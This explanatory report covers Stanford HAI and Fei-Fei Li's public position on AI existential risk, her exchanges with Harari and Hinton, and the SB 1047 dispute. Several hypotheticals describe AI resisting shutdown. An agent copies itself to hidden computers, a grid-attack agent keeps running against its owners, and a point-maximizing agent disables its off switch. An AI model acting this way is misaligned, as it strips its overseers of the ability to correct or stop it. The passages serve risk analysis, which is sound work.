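# Stanford HAI's public stance on existential risk and AI safety

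## The institute, its leaders and the terms of the dispute

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research institute at Stanford University that opened in March 2019. Its scholars study artificial intelligence and its effects on society, teach the subject to students, executives and civil servants, and advise governments on policy. Its best-known founder is Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who built ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled images. ImageNet helped set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, which trains large neural networks on data.

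Li also holds a distinct position in the debate over whether AI could wipe out humanity. Several of the field's most eminent researchers think it could, and some of them signed open letters in 2023 warning of the danger. Since that year, Li has argued that the harms AI already causes deserve more attention, and she has told lawmakers to go by "science, not science fiction". For most of that time she was co-director of HAI, which trains congressional staff, so readers can easily take her view to be Stanford's. Whether that is correct depends on what HAI is, who has run it, and whether and when it takes positions as an institute.

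### What HAI does and for whom

Li founded HAI with John Etchemendy, a philosopher who had been Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) also lists two computer scientists, Christopher Manning and James Landay, as founders. In May 2026, HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, a university programme that had built its own computing cluster. The combined body kept HAI's name.

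HAI draws on all seven of Stanford's schools, among them law, medicine and business, and had a network of more than 400 scholars before the merger. Its mission, according to Stanford HAI's *About* page, is "to advance humanity through AI and data science". Its most widely read publication is probably the AI Index, a yearly report on AI's progress and impact that first came out in 2017, two years before the institute opened. HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened in 2021, studies the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its researchers test language models on a common set of measures and score AI companies on how much they disclose about their products. Other HAI groups work on the economics of AI, on healthcare and on the design of AI for government offices.

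Much of this work reaches policymakers in Washington. Every August HAI runs a three-day Congressional Boot Camp on AI for senior staff from both parties and both chambers. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy* page, it has also trained federal employees in a programme it built with the General Services Administration and the White House budget office. In 2023 Li and the political theorist Rob Reich met President Biden to discuss American leadership in AI, and Li joined a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General.

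HAI has lobbied in particular for a National AI Research Resource, which it proposed in 2019. The resource would provide computing power and government data to academics, nonprofit researchers and start-ups who cannot afford their own. A bill in Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would establish it. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), HAI takes credit for having "envisioned and championed" the bill.

### Who has run it, and Li's other posts

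Li and Etchemendy were co-directors in HAI's early years, and both signed the opening letter of Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) in that role. Landay was acting co-director while Li was on leave from Stanford, according to an older list of Stanford HAI's *Leadership*. He became director in 2026. The exact date is unclear because HAI still captioned Li as co-director in February, but described Landay as "continuing" in the post when it announced the merger on 4 May. Russell Wald is executive director. Etchemendy remains a senior fellow and adviser.

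Li's title at HAI is now Founding Director and Senior Fellow. She also co-chairs its advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, and advises the university's current president, Jonathan Levin, on AI. These posts are influential, but Landay is the institute's director. Li was a co-director when she made her 2023 statements, but in December 2026 she speaks as a founder who no longer runs the institute.

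Li was a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at its cloud business from January 2017 to September 2018, while on sabbatical from Stanford, according to Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li* profile. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, a start-up that builds "world models", AI systems that let machines understand and move through three-dimensional space. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Radical Ventures led its early funding.

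On 28 September 2026 World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD. The price was $8.2 billion in stock. AMD said on 16 November that it had closed the purchase, according to *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026). Li is now AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. In late November HAI still listed her under all her Stanford titles.

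### What "human-centered" meant

The founders' phrase has three parts, which HAI matches to the letters of its name. AI should be guided by its impact on people (H), augment people rather than replace them (A), and draw on what scientists learn about human intelligence (I). In practice, the first part has meant bringing lawyers, doctors and social scientists into the work early. Since 2021, for instance, HAI has put grant proposals through an ethics and society review.

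This phrase is compatible with worry about very powerful AI, and the part about augmenting people even hints at that worry, since an assistant leaves a human in charge. But it is a principle for designers about what to build, and it does not cover what to do if a system meant as an assistant stops behaving like one.

Li discussed her approach to AI's dangers in public a few weeks after HAI opened, more than three years before ChatGPT. In April 2019 she held a ninety-minute conversation at Stanford with Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian and best-selling author. Nicholas Thompson, the editor of *Wired*, moderated. Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019) summarizes the event, so some of the exchange is missing, but the disagreement is clear enough.

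Harari feared that combining AI with biology, especially brain science, would make it possible to "hack humans". Someone could build an algorithm that understands people better than they understand themselves, then use it to manipulate, enhance or replace them. He said that in democracies, machines could quietly steer where people work, whom they date and how they vote, while a dictatorship could use the same technology to watch everyone around the clock.

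"Absolutely we need to be concerned," Li said, and she wanted research and policy to extend well beyond computer code. But she thought the discussion had gone beyond what the technology could do. She said machines were "very, very, very far" from consciousness or feelings of their own, and that the hype was part of what troubled her about AI. She also pointed out that many earlier inventions, including fire, could have caused similar catastrophes in the hands of would-be tyrants. Her own worries were more immediate: biased machine-learning systems, the lack of diversity in the field, privacy, and possible job losses. She said she woke up every day worried about diversity and inclusion in AI.

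The order of priorities Li became known for in 2023 already existed in 2019, so it did not begin as a reply to the people who signed the open letters.

The comparison with fire that Li made that evening is a decent answer to Harari, whose dictator is a human being misusing a tool, and she still reasons this way. When the biographer Walter Isaacson asked her about military AI in 2026, Gioino reported, she placed it in a line of tools that included stones, knives, fire, gunpowder and the airplane. The comparison is a much weaker answer to the fear that an AI system might act on its own against the people who run it, because fire does not pursue goals. Her remark about consciousness does not address that fear either, because a system could pursue an aim its makers never intended without feeling anything. Harari does not raise that possibility in the summary, however, so Li had no reason to answer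 it.

Her sense of the timing looks weaker now. In 2019 she called the technology "very nascent". In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Landay admitted that the founders had not known "how fast AI would transform life", and said the time left to shape it had become much shorter.

### Four terms for what could go wrong

Harari and Li were already discussing dangers that differed in scale and in how far off they were. In the later dispute, many people use one word for several of these dangers, so four terms need defining.

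| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | The risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects | A pathogen that someone designed with AI kills everyone |
| Catastrophic risk | The risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that falls short of extinction | A similar pathogen kills a million people before doctors contain it |
| Present harms | Harms AI already causes or is close to causing, such as disinformation, bias, privacy loss and job disruption | A hiring program marks down applications from women |
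| Loss of control | A situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them | An AI agent copies itself to outside computers before a shutdown, and its operators cannot find the copies |

Li sometimes uses "catastrophic" more loosely, to mean serious damage to society, such as the corruption of public debate. So when she says she worries about catastrophic risks, she may not mean mass casualties.

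The terms overlap because they classify risks in different ways. "Existential" and "catastrophic" describe the size of a harm, "present" describes its timing, and "loss of control" describes a cause, whose results could be trivial or existential. Harari's surveillance state, for example, is a present harm where police already use AI to track dissidents, but it would become an existential one only if it spread across the world and nobody could ever undo it.

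A harder case is an attack on a power grid. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to find flaws in the software that controls a region's electricity, and shuts the network down for three weeks in January. Hospital generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop, and thousands of people die. The death toll makes this a catastrophe, but someone who puts present harms first could fairly claim it too, since the flaws are in today's software, the attackers are people, and the attack requires no future machine. If the group got its ransom and told its AI agent to stop, but the agent carried on and the group could not shut it off, the same blackout would become a case of loss of control. It would still be nowhere near extinction, though a person who fears extinction would look closely at an AI system that had learned to keep control of infrastructure against its owners' wishes.

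Whether the grid attack counts as a present harm matters because the dispute over priorities is partly about money and lawmakers' time. If it does count, putting present harms first already includes testing powerful models for hacking ability, which is a good part of what people worried about extinction ask for. If "present harms" covers only bias, privacy, disinformation and jobs, the two camps really are competing. Anyone who says present harms should come first should specify which meaning they intend.

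Some policies would serve both camps, such as a single system for reporting harmful behaviour by AI. Stanford HAI (2025) and two other Stanford groups proposed one in their March 2025 advice to the White House science office on its plan for AI. It would be modelled on the systems that regulators keep for drugs and cybersecurity. They wanted it to cover concrete incidents, such as a medical system's wrong diagnosis, along with "more abstract concerns", for which they gave the example of an AI that generates biological pathogens.

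### When HAI speaks, and when its people do

That submission is about as close as HAI comes to an institutional position. It uses the phrase "we recommend" and asks the government to keep open models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) available and to fund the National AI Research Resource. HAI's campaign for the CREATE AI Act comes similarly close.

A leader's personal view is distinct from HAI policy, even when it appears on HAI's website. In February 2025, Li published an article in the *Financial Times* under her own name on how to govern AI. HAI linked to it and identified her as its co-director, which lends the article weight.

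Findings by scholars who work at HAI or have ties to it are a separate category. In November 2026, HAI published a brief by Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Daniel Ho on how public agencies should evaluate AI tools, but those three are responsible for its contents. Another HAI scholar could publish the opposite conclusion, and neither paper would show HAI's position.

HAI does not appear to have a published policy on taking positions. Under Stanford's university-wide policy, *Institutional Statements* (2024), leaders who speak for the institution should stay out of "political and social controversies" unless the matter directly affects the university's mission or its legal obligations. A footnote adds that faculty members may speak publicly as individuals even if they hold leadership posts. The Faculty Senate approved the policy in May 2024, and the trustees later affirmed it, according to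 Stanford University. The policy refers to a separate list of the officers it binds, so its text alone does not show whether HAI's director is one of them.

The rule protects Li's right to say what she likes about extinction as an individual. It took effect on 20 November 2024, so it did not apply when she wrote about the open letters in 2023, or when she opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

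The exception for the university's mission probably covers HAI's requests for research funding and open models, since academics depend on both. It is much less clear whether the exception would cover a statement that extinction risk is overblown or that it is urgent. The rule gives HAI a reason to stay silent on the question whatever its leaders believe, so its silence would be poor evidence of a view either way.

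Leaders' personal views and the institute's positions are not always easy to separate in practice. In December 2025 eight people, including Li, Etchemendy, Landay and Wald, answered another White House request, this time about scientific research. HAI presents the document as a response from "Stanford scholars", although nearly everyone who has led the institute signed it. To support the claim that well-made rules can curb serious harms without holding back innovation, a footnote in the March 2025 submission cites Li's *Financial Times* article and a paper on evidence-based policy by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. The submission thus uses a leader's personal article to support an institutional recommendation, though the claim does not commit HAI to any position on extinction.

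## Present harms first: the argument and the 2023 open letters

In the spring of 2023, two open letters made the dangers of advanced AI a political subject. In interviews over the next year, Li argued from three premises: AI is a tool without aims of its own, its social harms are more urgent than extinction, and talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. The second premise is the strongest, though it proves less than it seems to.

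### What the letters asked for

The pause letter came first, in March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories warned of "serious threats to society and humanity" and an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not have covered AI research in general or systems already on the market, so the request was narrower than many people assumed.

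The letter raised concerns about propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control over civilization. Someone who mainly feared fake news, or who disliked the speed of the commercial race, could sign it alongside someone who expected AI to kill everyone. The number of signatures therefore shows very little about how many people held either view.

The extinction statement left much less room for interpretation. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published it in May 2023. Signatories to the one-sentence statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, a law or a budget. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, as did Bengio. The organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press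 Release*.

At least one senior HAI scholar, Erik Brynjolfsson, also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies AI's effects on work, is listed as a professor and senior fellow at HAI. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed as an education fellow at Stanford. Both signed as individuals, but a prominent HAI scholar was willing to publicly place extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a risk while Li was co-director.

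A missing signature would be much weaker evidence. People leave letters unsigned because they dislike the wording or the other signatories, or because nobody asked them to sign. Li's interviews are a better guide to her view than either letter's list of signatories.

### Li and Hinton in Toronto

On 4 October 2023 Li discussed AI's dangers in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had used her ImageNet data in 2012 to show how well deep learning worked. Radical Ventures, the venture capital firm that hosted the event, said the two had never shared a stage before. HAI arranged a viewing at Stanford and advertised it in its *Simulcast* (2023). Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event* is a machine transcript with errors and no speaker labels, but the main exchange is easy to follow.

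The moderator, Jordan Jacobs, asked Hinton what worried him. Hinton began with unemployment, fake news and "battle robots", and treated them as separate problems. He then turned to the risk he had come to worry about most, that a better form of intelligence would take control and wipe humanity out.

Hinton argued that machines could become much smarter than people because they can share what they learn much faster. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data, then pool the results by sharing changes to perhaps a trillion numbers. A person explaining something conveys a few hundred bits per sentence. To be useful, machines would also need to set sub-goals, as a traveller to Europe must first get to the airport. Since control helps with almost any task, Hinton expected a system that sets sub-goals to seek more control, and he thought people could not stop one that was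 much more intelligent than they were. He admitted to "huge uncertainty" about his argument. He also saw some hope because machines did not evolve to be nasty and competitive, so people can decide how to make them.

Li divided Hinton's worries into extinction and everything else, which she called "catastrophic". She said extinction was "a really interesting thought process" for academics and think tanks. Hinton answered that he had believed the same for many years, when he thought the danger was a long way off. Li replied that machines would not act alone, because people are part of the process. She compared AI to nuclear weapons, which require uranium or plutonium, engineering and skilled people as well as a theory. She thought society would build guardrails and had "more than a fighting chance". But she also told Hinton that "this is something we need to be thinking about".

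In September 2024, Li also said that talk of existential harm ignores that AI is a physical system that sits in data centers and is tied to human society, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024), which summarizes her remarks.

This is a better argument against extinction than her comparison with fire. If AI depends on buildings, chips and electricity, people have places to intervene. But people can copy a model, unlike plutonium, which is also scarce. Hinton pointed out in Toronto that someone can store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run them again on other hardware. Running a large model still takes many specialized chips, so Li is right that there is something physical to guard, but people would have to start guarding it before the weights got out.

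The nuclear comparison also fits badly with leaving extinction risk to think tanks. Nuclear weapons have guardrails because governments took the worst case seriously and negotiated treaties about it.

Li counted AI weapons among the catastrophic risks and wanted treaties for them too. Gioino reported that in 2018 she had called weaponized AI contrary to her principles. Her calmer remarks to Isaacson in 2026 are not necessarily a reversal, since a person can expect armies to use AI and still want treaties. For disinformation, Li recommended research on authenticating digital content. On jobs, she hoped machines would take over grinding work and leave people with work they cared about. She added a risk of her own, a growing imbalance of power between companies and the public sector, and said no American university had the computing power to train a ChatGPT.

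Li had just mentioned the 2024 American election, and Hinton said he agreed with her "completely" that the other risks were more urgent, especially that year. The best-known exchange between the two camps thus ended with agreement on which problems were more pressing. Hinton and Li still disagreed about how likely the worst case was and whether extinction was a subject mainly for scholars. Hinton said that when he realized how well digital systems could share knowledge, he thought "we're history", while Li called herself less negative.

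### A tool can still have a goal

Li gave her fullest account of the premise that AI is a tool in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a spring 2024 interview in *Issues in Science and Technology*. "Tools don't have independent values", she said, because "their values are human values". She disliked even the phrase "AI's future" because, she said, nobody talks about the future of electricity or steam.

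This is convincing as a claim about responsibility. A company whose hiring program rejects women should not be able to blame the program, and Li's point is largely that developers and governments must answer for what they build and permit. By 2026 she was presenting part of this argument as a hope. In a podcast recorded before AMD bought her company, which 凤凰网 published as a Chinese transcript titled *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she called AI a means and not an end. She wanted people to think of it as enhancing humans, not replacing them, and added that this was at least what she hoped AI would be.

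The premise is much weaker as a prediction of how AI will behave. In Science Friday's *An AI Leader's Human-Centered Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), the radio programme's host, Ira Flatow, asked Li about people's fear that these tools may become more intelligent than their makers. Li replied that new technology always causes anxiety, as fire, electricity and the personal computer had. Her reply explains why people might be afraid, but it does not show that they are wrong.

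Later in the same interview she described how a neural network learns to recognize a cup. Its developers choose a goal, or "objective", such as telling cups from other things. They show the network many pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers after each mistake. Nobody writes the rule that the network ends up using. If every cup in the pictures stood on a kitchen table, the network might learn to look for tables. Its "values" would then be human only in the sense that people chose the goal and the pictures.

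Nothing in this process requires consciousness or free will. Here, a system has a goal if it chooses actions by how well they serve some result. Suppose developers build an agent to keep a website online and give it one point for each day the site is up during a ten-day period. There is a 30% chance that the operators will want to take the site down for the whole period. If the agent leaves the off switch alone, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. If it disables the switch, it gets 10. An agent that maximizes its points will therefore disable the switch, without any wish to live or resentment of its operators.

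The developers could subtract points for tampering, and any penalty above 3 would make the agent leave the switch alone. But they would have to anticipate tampering and every other shortcut the agent might find. This is Hinton's sub-goal argument on a small scale. It does not prove that he is right about real systems, since a language model does not necessarily add up points like this, and training can discourage attempts to gain control. But it does show that calling AI a tool does not answer his argument, because the agent in the example is a tool built by well-meaning developers and it still works against them.

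### Urgency and size

When Flatow suggested that Li did not believe AI posed an existential threat, she replied, "Let me be more nuanced with my answer." She said she respected the discussion "as a scholar" and called the direction of intelligent machines "a worthy topic", but "as of now" she saw more pressing risks in disinformation, changes to jobs, bias and invasions of privacy.

She had taken the same position a month earlier in MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*. Asked about Hinton's fears, she said she "absolutely" respected them, but that other "catastrophic risks to society" were "more pressing and urgent". Her examples were misinformation, disruption of work, bias and privacy. Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, a short notice about her interview with the *Guardian*, says that existential worries "are not her priority".

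That is a claim about order, and it is easy to mistake for a claim about size. A purely illustrative calculation shows the difference. Suppose AI's present harms cause 10,000 deaths a year, and suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people at some point in the next thirty years. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives the expected deaths:

| Harm | Calculation | Expected deaths over thirty years |
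|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 10,000 × 30 | 300,000 |
| Extinction | 0.1% × 8 billion | 8 million |

On these invented numbers, extinction is the larger problem by a factor of about 27, even though it would almost certainly not happen. Present harms would be the larger problem only if the chance of extinction were below roughly 0.004%. A person can therefore accept everything Li says about urgency and still think extinction matters more.

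The calculation is unfair to her in one respect, because bias and corrupted elections do most of their damage without killing anyone. It also leaves out what money can achieve. If a budget could prevent 20,000 deaths from present harms, spending it on preventing extinction instead would have to lower the probability of extinction by 2.5 in a million to prevent as many expected deaths. Nobody can measure whether a research programme has done that, whereas a regulator can test a hiring program for bias, order a change and test it again.

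The best reason for putting present harms first seems to be that people know how to fix them. Li came close to this argument in Toronto, where she wanted regulators to concentrate on the point where AI becomes a product and reaches people through medicine, finance or transport. But the argument would not justify ignoring a large danger that nobody yet knows how to fix, and it might even be a reason to spend more on research into that danger.

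Work on a distant harm can also be urgent now, for example if protection against loss of control takes ten years to develop and the danger is ten years away. Hinton's agreement in Toronto does not settle which harms should come first, partly because he singled out 2024, and a ranking that relied on that year's events needs to be defended again in 2026.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

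Li first stated her third premise fairly mildly. In Toronto she warned against talking "hyperbolically", especially to policymakers. On Science Friday she said she felt a responsibility to speak about social risks "because of the imbalance of the discussion". In February 2025 she made the complaint a rule for policy, "science, not science fiction", and by 2026 she was putting it first in her argument.

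At a Bloomberg event in June 2026, Fei-Fei Li said that "doomism" and utopian promises had left no room in public debate for anything else. CEOInterviews' *Fei-fei Li on AI public discourse* quotes her as saying that this left a "void", "where real people are seeking answers", and that the void caused anxiety.

She went further in a Bloomberg interview that August. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), a Chinese account of her appearance on Bloomberg's programme *The Circuit*, reports that she criticized Silicon Valley's extreme stories about human extinction and artificial general intelligence ruling over people. She thought they were drawing effort away from real policy work. Without naming a company or executive, she said that anyone who claims to know better than everybody else what is good for humanity is dangerous. These are the reporter's paraphrases. An English report, PYMNTS's *World Labs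 CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI*, dates Bloomberg's article to 19 August and concentrates on her fear of a public backlash. In both accounts she partly blames herself, saying "we've done a bad job communicating with the public".

Other critics go further and accuse companies of spreading fear on purpose. The linguist Emily Bender called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Li's claim does not depend on anyone's motives, since sincere warnings could crowd out other subjects just as well.

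Whether they do is a question of fact, and in Toronto and on Science Friday she offered only impressions. Some remarks in Toronto suggest the opposite. Jacobs said that governments had begun to take AI seriously in the months since Li and Hinton started speaking out. Hinton thought people now understood the whole range of problems. Li agreed that governments were listening, but she was more troubled by whom they listened to, and named "big tech and celebrity startups". If fear of extinction helped get politicians' attention, it may have given Li a larger audience for her own concerns.

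Americans in 2026 seem to notice AI's present harms despite the talk of extinction. PYMNTS cites a Pew finding that half of Americans are more worried than excited about AI in daily life, and reports that many communities have turned against data centers because of the water and energy they use. A poll like this cannot rule out that people might have objected even more without the talk of extinction.

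The effect is more plausible among lawmakers, because a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. If a committee set aside a bill on privacy or hiring bias to take up one about extinction, that would be good evidence for Li's claim.

By August 2026, Li had another reason for disliking extinction talk. She still wanted people's worries about work taken seriously, and 小小 reports her view that AI gives people dignity when it helps them do new things and takes it away when it replaces them. But she also told Bloomberg that unless America showed "a positive attitude and positive path toward AI, everybody loses". She was then running World Labs, which had raised $1 billion that February. This newer argument is in tension with her earlier case for focusing on present harms, because reports of lost jobs and data centers' water use also feed a backlash against AI.

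## "Science, not science fiction" as a rule for AI policy

On 7 February 2025, three days before a summit of world leaders in Paris, the *Financial Times* published Li's article on how to govern AI. Stanford HAI lists it as "Now More Than Ever, AI Needs A Governance Framework" in *Regulation, Policy, Governance*, its list of policy coverage. Li set out three principles for AI policy: it should be based on science, not science fiction; it should be pragmatic, not ideological; and it should support the whole AI "ecosystem", including universities and open-source programmers.

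Li gave the summit's keynote address and later explained her principles in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). She said governments should respect the science by first learning what the technology is, and be pragmatic by creating guardrails while protecting innovation. These principles allow for regulation, and in 2023 Li had told the Senate that it "falls upon the U.S. government" to lead in the ethical use of AI (PBS, 2025). But they leave open what counts as science when a danger has not happened yet.

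### Two readings of the rule

On a narrow reading of the rule, governments should act only on harms already observed. A broad reading extends this to any risk supported by good evidence, including forecasts and tests of AI models. Both readings rule out laws based on science fiction and allow laws against biased hiring software. The choice between them makes little difference for most of Li's own concerns.

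Whether the rule is read narrowly or broadly matters a great deal for a harm that has never occurred. Suppose evaluators ask 100 biology students to plan how to make a dangerous virus. Half use a search engine, and the other half also use a new AI model. Two students in the first group write a workable plan, compared with 20 in the second. On the narrow reading, a government has nothing to act on, because nobody has made the virus or fallen ill. On the broad reading, the test is evidence, though only about plans, not epidemics, and a government could reasonably tell the developer to fix the model before releasing it.

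The narrow reading has some merit, because forecasts are easy to make and a government that acted on every frightening one would needlessly hold back a lot of useful work. But waiting makes sense only for harms that a society can survive and learn from. The narrow reading would rule out any law against extinction risk, however good the evidence became, even though nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

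Li's own statements point to both readings. In the *Financial Times*, she urged policymakers to focus on AI as it is now, not on utopia or apocalypse, and stressed that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness, which is close to the narrow reading. Two months earlier, speaking in an individual capacity, she had told the UN Security Council that much about AI's risks "remains to be understood" and asked for a global research agenda to fill the gaps (Li, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*). That sounds more like the broad reading, although the risks she named (algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems) were familiar.

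Rob Reich, who was also in Paris as an HAI senior fellow, agreed with her, telling Stanford HAI that worries about AI consciousness and free will are science fiction. But he called it "a dangerous myopia" to dismiss safety concerns for the sake of faster development. People who agree that chatbots have no free will can therefore still disagree about whether to regulate future dangers.

### What SB 1047 required

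Six months before she published her rule, Li took a side on SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. The bill addressed harms that no AI model was known to have caused, and loss of control was one reason for it. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that danger.

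When Li published her objections on 6 August 2024, the current text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was the 3 July version. It applied to "covered models", meaning those that both took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

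The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition extended to other grave harms of similar severity, a category open to interpretation.

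Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol with specific tests, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and outside audits would begin in 2028. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a $100 million model. Later violations could bring penalties of up to 30%, and courts could also award damages.

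The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the ban covered commercial and public use but did not mention private or not-for-profit use, so its effect on a company that kept a dangerous model in-house was unclear.

SB 1047 fails the narrow reading of Li's rule because nobody had observed a critical harm. It fits the broad reading much better, since it would have required developers to test whether a danger is real. But Li did not call mass-casualty attacks science fiction when she opposed the bill. Most of her objections were about the bill's side effects, which fall under her other two principles.

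### Li's objections and the replies

Li (2024) set out her objections in *Fortune*, in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*. Yoshua Bengio replied in the same magazine nine days later with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), calling the bill a "light touch". According to a note under his article, Wiener's office had facilitated it, so it is best read as part of the campaign for the bill as well as a scientist's opinion. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded an AI company, replied to Li in an open letter, saying he was sure she had argued in good faith but thought she had some of the facts wrong.

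Li objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer responsible along with the person who misused it. She argued that no developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every use. Marcus replied that the bill required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of severe harms, not to predict every use.

The July text mostly supports Marcus. A developer broke the law by neglecting its own duties, not simply because someone else misused its model. A budding coder had no such duties unless they had developed a model that cost over $100 million or done a very large fine-tuning run on one. But Li was right that the original developer's duties extended to copies that other people had modified. The definition of critical harm also included harms a model "enabled", a loose word that the legislature later changed to "materially enabled",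 as the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows.

Bengio's defence also contains a tension. He praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks, but also wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". Under the July text, developers would largely have done that until audits began in 2028, although the state's attorney general could have sued them. The later text moved the first audits forward to 2026.

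In her strongest language, Li said the shutdown clause, which she called a "kill switch", would "devastate" open-source work because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. Bengio and Marcus answered that the clause did not apply to models outside the developer's control.

They were probably right, but the wording was untidy. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as one on a stranger's computer. The phrase about control applied only to derivatives until the later text extended it to the original model. Courts could also order a developer to delete a model, but only after it had caused injury or property damage, after a theft, or when it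 posed an imminent threat to public safety.

A better version of Li's worry is that students could lose access to powerful models even though no law applied to them. A company that wanted to publish a powerful model's weights would have needed reasonable assurance that neither the model nor other people's altered versions posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company cannot recall weights once they are public, so its lawyers might advise it to keep them private. Li raised this concern about students when she asked how universities could train the next generation without access to good models.

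Bengio largely accepted that consequence. For open models much more advanced than those of 2024, he wrote, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought this was right because release is irreversible, and he cited an open model that people were using to generate child pornography. The example shows that nobody can take back a released model, but SB 1047 would probably not have prevented that crime, which does not obviously fit the bill's definition of critical harm.

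### Would a university lab have qualified?

Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, but conceded in the same article that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. She worried that universities would cross it if governments gave them the funding she wanted for them. She also described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power or a cost of $100 million, but the bill required both.

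A rough calculation shows how far away most labs were. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters that is large enough to count as a covered model. A university lab wants to adapt it for medical research and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens (pieces of words). A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 400 billion × 1 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

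The bill's threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 12,500 times as many as the lab's project uses. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the project takes about 1,670 chip-hours and costs $5,000. Reaching the threshold would cost about $62 million. The lab would therefore not have been a "developer", and the duties for its medical model would have stayed with the company that trained the original.

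The law would have been even less likely to cover some labs. Meta's Llama 3.1, the most capable open-weight model of that summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, too few to make it a covered model, and the fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models. The bill also limited developers to individuals and nongovernmental bodies, which probably excluded the University of California, a public institution, but not Stanford.

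Li could fairly answer that the thresholds might have changed. A new state office could have reset the computing-power thresholds from January 2027, and the July text set no minimum cost to limit how low the one for fine-tuning could go. The legislature later added a $10 million minimum, which the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024) lists among the bill's thresholds. That largely met her concern about adapted models. A university that spent more than $100 million training its own model would still have had to comply, but it is hard to see why it should be exempt, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if a university trained it.

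The bill also included a public computing cluster called CalCompute, meant partly to widen access for researchers. Li had wanted such a cluster for years, but her article did not mention CalCompute.

### Bias and deepfakes

Li found it "most alarming" that the bill did not address potential harms "including bias and deepfakes". This objection is the closest to the narrow reading of her rule, and she was right that the bill covered neither. Marcus countered that Li said she favoured AI governance but had made no concrete suggestion for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks.

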